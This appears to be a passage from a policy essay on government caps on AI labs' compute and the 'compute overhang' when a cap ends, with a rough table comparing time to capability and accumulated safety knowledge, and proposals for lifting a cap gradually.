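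The need for large amounts of compute is mainly an argument against capping total compute, since a cap would leave fewer chips for monitoring and full-size experiments. A government could exempt both, but it would then have to classify uses of compute, as the other rules require, and do much of the auditing that makes those rules complicated.

### What happens when a cap ends

If the government lifts a cap after a year, a lab that has kept buying chips can move them back to capability research almost overnight. Larsen and colleagues accept that their own group's plan has this problem, which they call a compute overhang. In Dean and Larsen's example, most of the chips are serving customers, but a lab could turn customers away for a few months if it expected a large enough gain.

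The table gives a rough calculation for Dean and Larsen's example, based on Gan's assumptions. In the middle column, the lab returns to its old shares after 12 months.

| | No cap | Cap for one year | Cap throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months to the final level of capability | 18 | 20.5 | 25.3 |
| Safety knowledge by then | 100 | 136 | 187 |

When the cap ends, the lab is a little over four months behind its original schedule. It then advances about 29 per cent faster than an uncapped lab did at the same stage, because it has more chips by that time. It makes up almost half of the delay but never gets ahead of the original schedule. It reaches the final level with 36 per cent more safety knowledge. If all the freed chips go to customers and safety research keeps its old share, the gain is 14 per cent.

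Ending the cap suddenly would therefore waste part of the benefit, but on these numbers the lab would still be better off than without a cap. Larsen and colleagues point out that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained earlier. This could happen if the fast period came just as models were becoming dangerous and left people too little time to react to each new one. Several labs might also advance sharply in the same month, each afraid that the others would use their spare chips first.

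Better methods that labs invent but don't yet use could make the jump larger. Lifland warns that banning only large training runs would let labs keep accumulating these methods, and that China could steal them in the meantime. A cap on all capability research also slows their invention, which is a good reason to prefer it.

The size of the overhang also depends on which kind of limit a government chooses. When a cap on total compute ends, a lab has no spare chips to switch to capability research. It may have saved a lot of money, but it would have to order chips and wait for data centres, so it would speed up more gradually. A cap on capability research alone restricts safety work less, but it leaves labs with more compute to switch over when it ends, partly because customers keep paying for new chips during the cap.

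A government could reduce the jump by raising the cap a few percentage points at a time and stopping if incidents became more frequent. It would need to announce the schedule in advance. A lab that expected the cap to end on a known day would plan its largest training run for the day after, but a gradual increase would give it less reason to wait.
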